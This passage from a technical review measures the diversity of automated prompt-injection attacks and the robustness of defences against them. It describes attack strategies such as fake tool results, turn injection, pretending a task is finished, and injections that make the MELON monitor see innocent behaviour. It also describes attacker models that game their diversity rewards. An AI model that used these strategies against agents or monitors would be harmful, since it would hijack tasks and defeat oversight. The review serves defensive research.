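The similarities in this example are invented. Any two of A, C and D share 60% of their words, and each shares 10% with B. The cosine similarity is 0.9 between any two of A, B and D, and 0.5 between C and each of the others, because the gardening question changes C's meaning. The technique similarity is 1 if two attacks have the same label and 0 if they don't. A, B and C have the same label and D has a different one, so the eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is exp(0.75 ln(4/3) + 0.25 ln 4), or about 1.8.

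| Basis for similarity | Most different attack | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | B | 0.65 | 3.1 |
| Embeddings | C | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Technique labels | D | 0.50 | 1.8 |

A tester who could keep only A and one other attack would choose B if measuring difference by words, C if by embeddings, and D if by technique. Only D would add a second technique. The set covers 2 of PIAtlas's 34 techniques, or about 6%. If D had failed, coverage would drop to 3%, but the other figures would stay the same because they don't depend on whether an attack works.

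The Vendi score for the same four attacks ranges from 1.8 to 3.1 depending on the similarity function, so any weakness in that function affects the score. It tracks variety better than average distance does because it keeps rising steadily as a set gains variety. If a large collection is split evenly among two, four or eight unrelated kinds of attack, the average distance is about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the time needed to compute the score generally grows with the cube of the collection's size. Friedman and Dieng give a much faster method for similarities based on embeddings.

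The Vendi score also gives little weight to rare attacks. If one technique accounts for 91% of a collection and nine others for 1% each, the score based on technique labels is only about 1.65. A low score helps identify an unbalanced training set, but the count of ten techniques matters more for finding weaknesses, because one working technique is enough to break a target. Damianakis and Psounis make this argument for coverage, since an evaluation that omits the class of attack the target resists least will overstate the target's robustness, however hard it tests the other classes.

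### How attackers game the measures

The disagreements become a serious problem when an attacker is rewarded for scoring well on one of these measures. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents RL-Hammer, a prompt injection attacker that tended to settle on the same pattern for every goal. The researchers therefore trained further versions with an extra reward for variety, measured in different ways. In the table, lower similarity means more variety.

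| Extra reward based on | BLEU overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a judge model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge model | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embeddings | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Each attacker improved greatly on the measure it trained on and still succeeded almost every time. But Wen and colleagues read the attacks and found the same underlying strategy throughout. The attacker rewarded for low word overlap changed the capitalisation and swapped words. The one rewarded for distance in meaning put an unrelated question before each attack, such as why a farmer would wear a watch on a particular hand, then reused the same wording. Attacks B and C above are simplified versions of these two tricks.

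The measures don't reliably reveal each other's failures either. Training against BLEU slightly raised embedding similarity, which might have alerted a tester. But the attacks from the attacker trained on embeddings also scored as varied on BLEU, and the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated them almost perfectly varied. With both text-based rewards, the attacker's embedding similarity fell to 0.18, below the 0.27 of the bare malicious requests it started from, even though its attacks all used one strategy.

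Wen and colleagues found that attackers trained from different random starting points sometimes settled on different strategies, such as a polite, deferential request or a stern command. A developer could get more variety by training several narrow attackers and pooling their attacks. This takes several training runs, and another run may not find anything new.

### A dictionary of strategies

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions of how attacks work instead of their text. A language model reads each successful injection and writes one or more records, each with a short name for the strategy, the passage that uses it, and an explanation of how the passage diverts the agent. The explanation leaves out the particular task, because details such as email addresses and account numbers can otherwise dominate a comparison. An embedding model then turns each explanation into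 a vector.

Thousands of these explanations contain many near-duplicates, and some describe several strategies at once. PIPETTE therefore learns a dictionary, a much smaller set of vectors that can be combined to approximate all the explanations:

minimise ½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁, with no column of *D* longer than 1

The columns of *X* are the explanations, the columns of *D* are the strategies in the dictionary, and *Γ* contains the weight of each strategy in each explanation. The first term is the error in reconstructing the explanations. The second term adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. The constant *α* sets the strength of this effect. Without the limit on the length of the strategy vectors, the algorithm could reduce the second term just by making the vectors longer and the weights smaller.

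A language model then names and describes each strategy from the explanations that best reconstruct it, and the system merges strategies whose descriptions nearly match. One strategy in the dictionary is to pretend that the agent's task is finished and to reset its instructions. Another is to disguise the attacker's goal as an item in the agent's own workflow.

To score a new attack, PIPETTE extracts its explanation, turns it into a vector *x* and finds the weights *γ* that minimise ½‖*x* − *Dγ*‖² + *λ*‖*γ*‖₁, where *λ* plays the same role as *α*. The largest weights identify the closest known strategies. A mixture of loosely related strategies can approximate an unfamiliar one, so a grader model also reads the attack alongside the descriptions of the closest strategies and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain it. The Explainability Score (ES) is this rating rescaled to between 0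 and 1 and averaged over the attack's records.

During training, the attacker earns a novelty reward on top of its reward for success:

*r* = *S* × (1 − ES)

Here *S* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, so the attacker gains nothing by writing strange text that doesn't work. Suppose the dictionary contains only the claim of authority from the four attacks above. B and C should score close to 1 and earn almost no extra reward. If the grader gives D a rating of 2, its ES is 0.25 and its reward 0.75.

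If the dictionary were fixed, the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and keep repeating that strategy. Padmakumar and colleagues' fixed set of old attacks has the same weakness. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals during training. It keeps the earlier records and adds only new ones that the current dictionary explains poorly, so a repeated strategy soon stops earning the reward.

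### When the older attackers stopped finding strategies

The same score can show whether an attacker is still finding new strategies. He, Wang and colleagues trained RL-Hammer and the *PISmith* (2026) attacker, which gets a bonus for less predictable wording, for 250 steps each. Every 25 steps, they built a dictionary from all the successful attacks so far and measured how well it explained ChatInject, a separate family of attacks that imitates chat formatting. An attacker that kept finding relevant strategies should have had a steadily rising score.

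RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 against Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE's attacker later reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two targets. PISmith broke about twice as many training tasks on Qwen3-4B as RL-Hammer did, so its extra successes seem to have come from reusing strategies. He, Wang and colleagues also trained defenders on each of the three sets of attacks, and those trained on PIPETTE's were the hardest to break.

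The downward drift suggests a problem with the measure, because a dictionary built from more attacks ought to explain at least as much as before. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the reconstruction error, so the algorithm used its limited dictionary entries on them and lost rarer ones. If so, the curve partly reflects how repetitive PISmith's attacks were, not only how many strategies it had found. ChatInject is also just one family of attacks, so an attacker could discover many strategies that ChatInject doesn't use without raising its score.

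The two language models can introduce errors. If the extractor describes one strategy in two ways, the second description may look new and earn a reward. The extractor might also record C's gardening question as a distraction strategy, and the attacker could then go back to adding irrelevant text. If the grader accepts vague matches, a new strategy may earn no reward. He, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the grader against human labels. The scores on ChatInject are some evidence that the attacker did not just game its reward, because it was rewarded for the novelty of its attacks and not for those scores. A human check of even a few hundred extracted strategies would be stronger evidence.

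### Searching for success or for novelty

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measured what a search loses when it aims only at success. Its system attacks agents in the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, but chooses its own goals and insertion points. After every test, the system updates a map of how outside text could reach the agent and lead to an action. Its Explore component proposes tests of goals and routes that have not yet worked, while its Exploit component repairs near misses and builds on what has worked.

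ASPIRE counts a unique vulnerability as a combination of consequence, injection method and environment for which at least one test succeeded.

| Search | Attack success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The Exploit search looks better than the Explore search on success rate alone, but it found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. One of the more surprising attacks the system found was an injection in the title of a Slack channel with no messages. The agent read the title and invited outsiders to the workspace.

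The difference arises partly because the researchers limited the Exploit search to candidates from an initial survey of the agent. It also provides little information about techniques. The 96 vulnerabilities involve 43 consequences but only six injection methods, so most of the variety is in what the attacker achieved and where the text went in. ASPIRE's count is therefore much less useful to a tester looking for new ways to write an injection than to one deciding which parts of the agent to protect.

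Variety in one respect can also hide a lack of variety in another. The researchers measured variety in each respect with a normalised entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ / ln *K*, where *p*ₖ is the share of vulnerabilities in category *k* and *K* is the number of categories. The entropy is 1 when the categories are equally common and 0 when all the vulnerabilities fall into one category. Runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash and with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as attacker had almost the same entropy for methods, about 0.77. For consequences, the larger model scored 0.90, while the smaller one scored 0.59 because it kept returning to a few kinds of harm.

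The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. PI-Guard, a classifier that screens outside text, lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%. MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for suspicious repeated actions, lowered it only to 51.0%, but it removed more of the 96 unique vulnerabilities (18, compared with 12 for PI-Guard). All six injection methods still worked against both defences.

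### Comparing collections of equal size

A count of techniques or vulnerabilities grows with the number of attacks, even if their source stays the same. The source above used one technique in 91% of its successes and nine others in 1% each. A random sample of 10 successes contains 1.9 techniques on average, a sample of 100 contains 6.7, and a sample of 1,000 almost always contains all ten. Someone who compared the smallest sample with the largest could wrongly conclude that they came from two sources, one five times as varied as the other.

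The Vendi score has a similar problem because it can't exceed the number of attacks in the set. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many attacks. A fair comparison uses random samples of the same size from each collection and averages the results over many draws, as Damianakis and Psounis did for AutoPI and its rivals.

The same problem could affect ASPIRE's result. Each component can propose up to eight tests in each of eight rounds, so a run with both can have twice as many tests as a run with one. That might explain some of the increase from 81 to 96. It is less likely to explain the gap between 24 and 81, unless the Exploit search ran far fewer tests than the Explore search. PIPETTE's dictionaries also came from collections of different sizes. On Qwen3-4B, its attacker supplied 8,299 successful injections, PISmith's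 7,132 and RL-Hammer's 4,282. Size alone probably doesn't explain PIPETTE's higher score, since PISmith had nearly as many injections and its score hardly rose.

Testers can also compare attackers on equal budgets instead of equal numbers of successes. This measures how many different techniques each attacker finds within the budget, rather than how varied its successes are. An attacker that rarely succeeds but uses a different technique each time will do well when compared on equal numbers of successes, but may do badly on equal budgets.

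### Estimating what is still missing

None of these measures says how much a collection lacks. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. The Good–Turing estimate uses the species they saw exactly once. If *f*₁ is the number of such species among *n* animals, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately

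*U* ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose a red team has 1,000 successful attacks, including 40 techniques that each appear only once. The estimated chance that the next success uses a new technique is 40/1,000, or 4%. This is the chance that a success picked at random from the 1,000 uses a technique that doesn't appear among the other 999, which is true of exactly 40 of them.

The 4% is a share of future successes, so the team should expect about four of the next 100 to use techniques that didn't appear in the first 1,000. It doesn't measure how many techniques are missing. A single technique that accounted for 4% of successes would almost certainly have turned up already, so the missing share must consist of many rarer ones.

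Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to fuzzing. Each input is like an animal, and the path it takes through the program, or the error it exposes, is its species. Before this, someone who had run a fuzzer for a week without finding a bug had no sound way to judge what the week of testing had achieved. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimated chance of finding a new species is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because an input that exposed a first error would belong to a new species. A red team could apply the same reasoning to attacks. If it sorts a target's responses to 3,000 attacks into kinds, none of them harmful, and three kinds appear only once, the estimated chance that the next attack produces a new kind is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The chance that it produces the first harmful response should be no higher than about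 0.1%.

The estimate depends heavily on the labels. The example with 40 rare techniques would be impossible with PIAtlas's closed list, which has only 34. An open list can include new techniques, but labelling errors may be counted as new techniques too. If a labelling model wrongly gives a separate new name to each of 20 successes out of 1,000 (2%), it creates 20 false techniques that each appear once, which adds two percentage points to the estimate.

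Adaptive search violates the Good–Turing estimate's assumption that every success is an independent draw from the same source, because an attacker that learns changes the source. When a trained attacker keeps reusing one pretext, few techniques appear only once and the estimate approaches zero. This correctly predicts that the same attacker will find little new, but it doesn't measure what a different attacker would find. Conversely, a sweep like AutoPI's can produce many techniques that appear only once, which raises the estimate.

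Böhme tested the estimate on the fuzzer AFL, which is also adaptive. Over the equivalent of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. But a reinforcement learning attacker can change much more than a fuzzer, because training changes the model that writes the attacks. It is safer to stop training, generate a fresh sample from the frozen attacker and apply the estimate to that sample. The result describes the frozen attacker under fixed conditions, so a tester could compare several attackers by repeating the procedure with each.

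### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Even if a test covers every technique, its thousand attacks can miss failures that appear among a million users. A query that a model refuses every time in a short test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measure this chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability, *p*, and use it to forecast these failures.

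If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10%. A few queries usually account for much of the risk, so the forecast is mainly about how the highest probability grows with the number of queries, *n*.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of *n* among the most dangerous queries. They fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it.

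Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous query has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in a typical set of 100 and 10⁻⁴ in a typical set of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in *ψ* means that it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast probability of the most dangerous query is therefore about 0.2% in a set of 10,000 and 1.7% in a set of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have recorded no failures.

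The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude models from 2024 as targets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single most dangerous query were that close. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety test, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

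A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and a line fitted through ten points can shift a lot when the test set changes. Most of the experiments also measured *p* from the probabilities the model assigned to a particular harmful text. This is much faster than sampling thousands of answers, but outsiders often lack access to those probabilities.

The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. It can extend the results for a known kind of attack to far more attempts. But if the test contained only claims of authority, the forecast would cover only those, and a fake error message could still succeed on the first try.

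## Why tests and training on one attack style leave defences brittle

A target is only as robust as its defence against the kind of attack it resists least. Testing with a collection built around one style of attack can miss that weakness, and training on the same collection can improve a model's scores without fixing it.

### A test without the weakest class

Damianakis and Psounis state the argument for tests as an inequality. Let *C* be the full set of attack classes. The survival rate *R*ᵢ is the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacker who may use only class *i*. A test that covers a smaller set of classes, *S*, measures the lowest survival rate within *S*:

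min *R*ᵢ over *S* ≥ min *R*ᵢ over *C*

Unless *S* includes the weakest class, the test overstates the target's robustness.

Suppose the Slack agent has the following survival rates, which are invented.

| Class | Example | Survival rate | Share of a benchmark's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | A claim of authority | 95% | 45% |
| Obfuscation | Another language | 90% | 45% |
| Structural spoofing | A fake tool result | 40% | 10% |

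If a test includes only claims of authority and attacks in other languages, the agent's worst survival rate is 90%, but an attacker who writes fake tool results would lower it to 40%. An attacker who can choose a class for each scenario may lower it further. Out of 100 scenarios, the three classes break 5, 10 and 60. The agent survives 40 scenarios if the 60 include all the others, but only 25 if no scenario is broken by more than one class.

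Adding the weak class to the benchmark doesn't solve the problem if the tester reports only an average. With the shares in the table, average survival is about 87%. If the developer raised the survival rate against fake tool results from 40% to 80%, the average would rise by just four points.

The inequality also assumes the best possible attacker in each class, and automated attackers fall short of that. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. On one set of tool-use scenarios, a general adaptive attacker failed against the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, failed in 36%.

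A perfect general attacker would have done at least as well as the restricted one, because it could have used turn injection too. The actual general attacker must have missed available attacks, perhaps because it used too many attempts on other techniques. The model's survival rate against a free attacker is therefore at most 36%, but a tester who ran only the general attack would have reported 60%.

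Google now rewards its red-teaming system for finding new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings, according to Damianakis and Psounis. The Italian news site Punto Informatico reported that Gemini 4 Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests. Readers can't tell from this single average how the model does against the class of attack it resists least. Mowshowitz, who went through the 217-page safety report, complained that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant.

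Old attacks can also give false reassurance when a tester compares two models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than the version before it, so testing with those attacks alone would have shown a clear gain in security. CAISI and its British colleagues then wrote attacks for the new model, which revealed substantial weaknesses that the old attacks had missed.

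A test can omit goals as well as techniques. CAISI's staff added three kinds of goal that AgentDojo lacked, which were running a program from an untrusted address, stealing a user's data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. They frequently got the agent to pursue all three. A tester also cannot infer resistance to attack from a model's general ability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, across the 13 models in the 2025 contest, the number of successful attacks did not vary consistently with capability.

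### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. The reported attack success rates had originally been near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

The automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues all ran the same kind of loop, which proposes candidate texts, scores the results, selects the best and updates how it proposes more. One version trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, another used a genetic search in which a language model rewrote candidates, and a third used the target's gradients. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the method they expected to work best and allowed it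 plenty of computation, because they were testing whether the defence could be broken, not how efficiently.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark off outside text, repeat the user's request or warn the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
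| Filters that classify text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time, 95% for MELON |

Many of the attacks succeeded by violating an assumption behind the defence. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. An attack can get past this reminder by presenting the malicious step as something the agent must do to complete the request. Filters look for text that seems to override the user, so the search produced text that read like routine notes about company policy.

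MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise the tool output, and checks for repeated actions. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without using any information about how the defence worked. The success rate rose to 95% when an attacker who knew exactly how MELON worked wrote injections that told the model to behave innocently when summarising.

On a subset of scenarios and defences, static attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the contestants as a group succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the contestants, because the group was credited with a case if any one of its hundreds of members succeeded.

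Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers new techniques, feedback from the target and far more attempts than the original tests allowed, so the results don't show how much of each gap came from missing techniques. The same types of attack worked with or without the prompting defences, which had blocked particular texts but not any whole type of attack. The researchers also warn against ranking the twelve defences by these figures, because the benchmarks differed.

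He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in a smaller comparison, reported in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven defences on the open-weight model Qwen3-4B and recorded the success rate of the strongest attack against each. The average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. The gap is partly a product of the study's design, because the researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computation, ran the adaptive ones on 40 cases that they already knew to be vulnerable.

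Most of these defences were added to models that are now old. Damianakis and Psounis point out that the adaptive attackers they compared rarely broke Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic had trained to resist injections. The attackers and budgets differed from those of Nasr and colleagues, so this is only rough evidence that a developer's own training now protects better than the published add-ons did.

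### Learning the marks of an attack

Different rules can earn a model the same reward in adversarial training. Suppose every injection in the training set contains an urgent command. The model could learn to ignore outside text that contains urgent commands, or it could learn to do only what serves the user's request. Both rules work perfectly on the training set and on any test in the same style, but the first fails on injections that contain no urgent command.

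| What the agent reads | If it ignores urgent commands | If it does only what serves the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| An injection like those in training | Resists | Resists |
| The same demand worded as a calm project note | Obeys | Resists |
| A harmless email with an urgent tone that the user needs summarised | Discards it | Summarises it |

Training does not favour the better rule unless it includes cases like the last two. He and colleagues argue that existing defences, including those trained into a model's weights, mostly check whether outside text resembles a known attack. For example, their search found an injection that put the attacker's goal in a past-tense account of finished work and contained no command for a trained defence to recognise.

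A model can also learn where attacks usually appear. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training early versions of the model to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. The model may have learned to associate injections with tools and, as a result, to treat the user's message as more trustworthy.

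### Two templates and an unseen family

He et al. tested the danger of narrow training in a pilot experiment for ReTA, the training method they proposed in June 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of static attacks and attacks that RL-Hammer had generated against it. The generated attacks clustered on two templates, one of them AgentDojo's stock "important message". After training, the model was better at resisting attacks like those in its training set, but the success rate of attacks from InjecAgent, a family not in the training set, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

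Damianakis and Psounis attribute this rise to adding the clustered attacks. Their experiment does not isolate that effect, because it compares the model before any adversarial training with the model after training on the whole mixture. Measuring the effect of the generated attacks separately would require another model trained on the static attacks alone. The rise also amounts to only about 21 of the 420 attacked cases.

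Although narrow training made one family of attacks more effective against this model, it lowered the average success rate across all the unseen static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%. A genetic search that adapted to the model succeeded 40.0% of the time after training, which He and colleagues present as a failure of the defence, but it had succeeded 57.5% of the time before.

The researchers then tested directly whether training on more varied attacks improves defence. They ran RL-Hammer with and without a reward for unfamiliar strategies, divided each run into phases of 50 steps, and trained a separate defender on the attacks from each phase. They then looked at ChatInject, an attack the defenders had not seen. Without the reward, RL-Hammer's attacks came to resemble known strategies more closely, and ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% against the first defender to 25% against the last.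 With the reward, the attacks grew less familiar, and ChatInject's success rate fell from 50% against the first defender to 20% against the last.

The trend fits the theory, but the first phases of the two runs don't. They scored almost the same for familiarity (0.80 and 0.78), yet one produced a defender that failed 20% of the time and the other produced one that failed 50% of the time. Something other than this measure of variety had a large effect, and the runs ended only five points apart.

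### When the larger attack set gave the weaker defender

The same four researchers published PIPETTE in November 2026, with a larger test of how the choice of training attacks affects a defender. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark, against Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They kept every injection that worked and used each collection to train a new defender. PISmith looked like the better attacker. On Qwen3-4B, it broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and supplied the larger collection.

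The defender models learned in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to repeat, with an injection present, the actions the original model took without one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself and earns a reward when it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's task.

The defenders then faced three attacks they had not seen, on 40 AgentDojo tasks: ChatInject, which is static, and two adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack against each defender. The last column is for defenders trained on attacks from PIPETTE's own attacker.

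| Defender | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four settings. He et al. think this is probably because the extra successful attacks reused strategies already in the collection, so the defender saw more tasks but few new kinds of attack.

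The evidence for this is thin. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. For two groups of 40, that is a difference of 20 percentage points, a little under twice the sampling error of about 11 points. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each, and one of them favours PISmith. If the two collections were equally good, RL-Hammer's would still come out ahead in at least three of four independent comparisons about 31% of the time. The collections also hardly differed in size on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,783 injections from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer.

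The 40 tasks are also an unusual sample. He and colleagues chose ones on which static attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B, because an adaptive search on all 420 cases would have taken too many resources. They describe the results as a stress test. Many of the tasks are closely related, since all ten from Slack share one attacker goal and seven of the ten from the travel agency share another. A defender that is weak against one of those goals could lose several tasks at once, which makes chance differences larger than they would be with 40 unrelated tasks.

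Scoring a defender by the most successful of three attacks fits the weakest-class argument, but it leaves out how the defender did against the other two. A defender that failed against one attack on 19 tasks and never failed against the others would get the same 47.5% as one that failed against all three on 19 tasks.

RL-Hammer and PISmith differ in more than the variety of their attacks. They have different training rules and write different numbers of attacks per task, and PISmith's injections came from about twice as many Qwen3-4B tasks. Both soon stopped finding strategies that helped to explain ChatInject, but this doesn't show that PISmith's collection was less varied than RL-Hammer's, as the low-coverage explanation requires. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause.

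PIPETTE's results are stronger evidence, because training on its attacks produced the most robust defender in all four settings. Its attack set was also the largest for each model, so a large set is not harmful in itself. But PIPETTE broke more of the practice tasks than either rival, including 41% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 27% for PISmith and 25% for RL-Hammer. Its defenders therefore trained on a wider range of tasks as well as strategies, and either could explain the improvement.

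*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025), the work on jailbreaks from which PIPETTE takes its strategy dictionary, ran a cleaner experiment that kept the size of the training set fixed and changed only how many strategies it contained. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary, robustness to unseen attacks improved when the same number of training examples covered more skills, meaning reusable ways of building an attack. A likely reason is that new jailbreaks often recombine skills from earlier ones, so a model trained on those skills is better prepared for the combination. The result concerns jailbreaks, where the model may simply refuse. An agent under injection also has to finish the user's task, and nobody has yet repeated the fixed-size comparison in that setting.

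### Narrow training that did transfer

Training on a few styles of attack can protect against others. SecAlign, published in 2025, trained a model to prefer answers that follow the user's instructions over those that follow injected ones. The training used only two simple types of attack, yet its developers reported robustness to stronger attacks that the model had not seen. Rapid Response's filter blocked most mutated versions of the attacks it trained on. Even AdvGRPO, whose attacker relied almost entirely on fictional pretexts, gave its defender some protection against old persona jailbreaks.

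How far this protection extends depends on the attacker. Meta-SecAlign, SecAlign's successor, held the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks to 2%, but the adaptive search of Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. In the PIPETTE experiments, a smaller version of Meta-SecAlign kept the success rate of static attacks below 1% on average, and a genetic search succeeded on only 12.5% of the 40 tasks.

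The 12.5% success rate is weak evidence for the defence, because the same search succeeded on only 17.5% of those tasks against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues used a small model with four billion parameters to write the attacks, and a small target may also try to carry out the attacker's task and fail. An adaptive test provides little information about a defence unless it can break the undefended model.

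The ReTA pilot adds that transfer can vary from one unseen attack family to the next. Damianakis and Psounis report that the study that introduced HarmBench found adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike those used in training. GPT-5.6's results on held-out tasks can't show how far its resistance extends to new techniques, because the attacks came from the same attacker it had trained against.

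### Attack strength and the method of training

Nasr and colleagues consider the timing of training attacks more important than their variety. In earlier research on image classifiers, training on a fixed set of altered images failed as soon as an attacker adapted. Meaningful robustness came only from methods that searched for new attacks against the current model throughout training. By this account, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign failed because their training attacks were too weak or fixed too early, and adding more kinds of weak attack would not have helped.

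But the image classifiers became robust only to the space of attacks that the search covered. Researchers can define that space exactly for images, for instance as every change to the pixels below a certain size, but they have no comparable definition for text. An attacker that keeps adapting during training can still leave out a whole technique, as OpenAI found when GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of attacks against a single defender. For language models, an attacker's strength is therefore hard to separate from the variety of its attacks, because a strong attacker has to find techniques that the defender has not yet learned to resist.

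The method of training can matter more than the choice of attacks. In the PIPETTE experiments, fine-tuning produced a more robust defender than reinforcement learning for both models and all three attack collections. With PISmith's attacks on Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning cut the worst success rate from 47.5% to 12.5%, a larger change than any from switching collections.

In ReTA, the pilot's defender allowed unseen static attacks to succeed 19.6% of the time on average. When the researchers kept fine-tuning but also taught the model to reason about whether its next action followed from the user's request, that rate fell to 4.19%, and the genetic search's success rate fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. This reasoning addresses the wrong rule directly because it makes the model compare its planned action with the user's request, which an outside attacker cannot rewrite.

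PIPETTE combines varied attacks with a similar check. Before each action, the model looks for attempts to redirect it and confirms that the action serves the user. During training, PIPETTE also compares how likely each word of the model's output would be under two added instructions, one to ignore the injection and one to follow it. Words that are more likely under the first instruction earn a higher reward, which gives the model more precise feedback than a single pass or fail for the whole task.

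On Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks alone cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.19% to 3.57%. Adding the reasoning check brought it to 2.38%, and adding the word-level feedback brought it to 1.43%. Most of the reduction came before either addition, but there was no matching run with less varied attacks, so it is unclear how much of it was due to variety.

The full method also withstood adaptive searches on larger models. On GPT-OSS-20B, it cut the genetic search's success rate from 92.5% to 10%. On Qwen3.6-27B, it cut the rate from 70% to 5%, compared with 30% for SecOPD, another trained defence. Both models were clearly vulnerable without a defence, so these reductions are stronger evidence than the one on Llama-3.1-8B. But the attackers received no information about how PIPETTE works, and similar information about MELON had raised success against it from 76% to 95%.

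He and colleagues also trained their defender only once, on attacks found against the original model. They acknowledge that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that exist only in the retrained model.

### Usefulness lost

Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak. But an agent that refuses to read a suspicious email fails the user who asked for a summary of it, and the attacker has still disrupted the work.

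He and colleagues measured this by testing each defender from the PIPETTE experiment on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attack present. The untrained Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of them, and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2%.

| Defender | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
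| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

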